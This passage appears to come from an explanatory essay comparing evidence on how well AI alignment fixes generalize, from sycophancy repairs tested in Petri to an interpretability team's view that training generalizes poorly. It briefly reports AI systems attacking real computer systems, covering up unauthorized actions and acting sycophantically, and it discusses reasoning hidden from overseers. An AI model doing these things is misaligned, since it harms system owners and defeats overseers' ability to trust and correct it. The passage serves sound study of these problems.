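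The tests outside the training cases matter more to a developer. The best methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had not seen. They still worked in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations in which a user tries to draw out bad behaviour, and when used to train models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. On the grades of fix transfer, these results cover new cases, a different style of testing and other models, which is a wider range than most of the image studies tested. They do not cover ordinary use, and each test was for a failure that somebody had defined beforehand.

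Another assessment from Anthropic is much less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey first gives practical reasons for concern, noting that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

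The two accounts are compatible because they concern different problems. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy starts with a description of the failure and a score that measures its progress after each attempt. Someone trying to make a model honest in general has no such score, only samples of situations that might reveal dishonesty. A repair can do well on every sample and still not cover the situation that causes harm, as happened when chat tests missed misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Lindsey's account is also a judgement from experience across many training efforts, while Chen and colleagues report controlled measurements on ten chosen failures. Developers can't use either result to predict how broadly a particular new repair will generalize.

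Lindsey's team has responded by shifting towards finding the root causes of specific incidents and predicting how training will affect a model's behaviour. These investigations often depend on knowing what happened inside the model when it acted, and its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to that. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A developer who trains such a model on good reasons can read the reasons it gives afterwards, but will increasingly need to examine its activations to see whether those reasons influence its behaviour.
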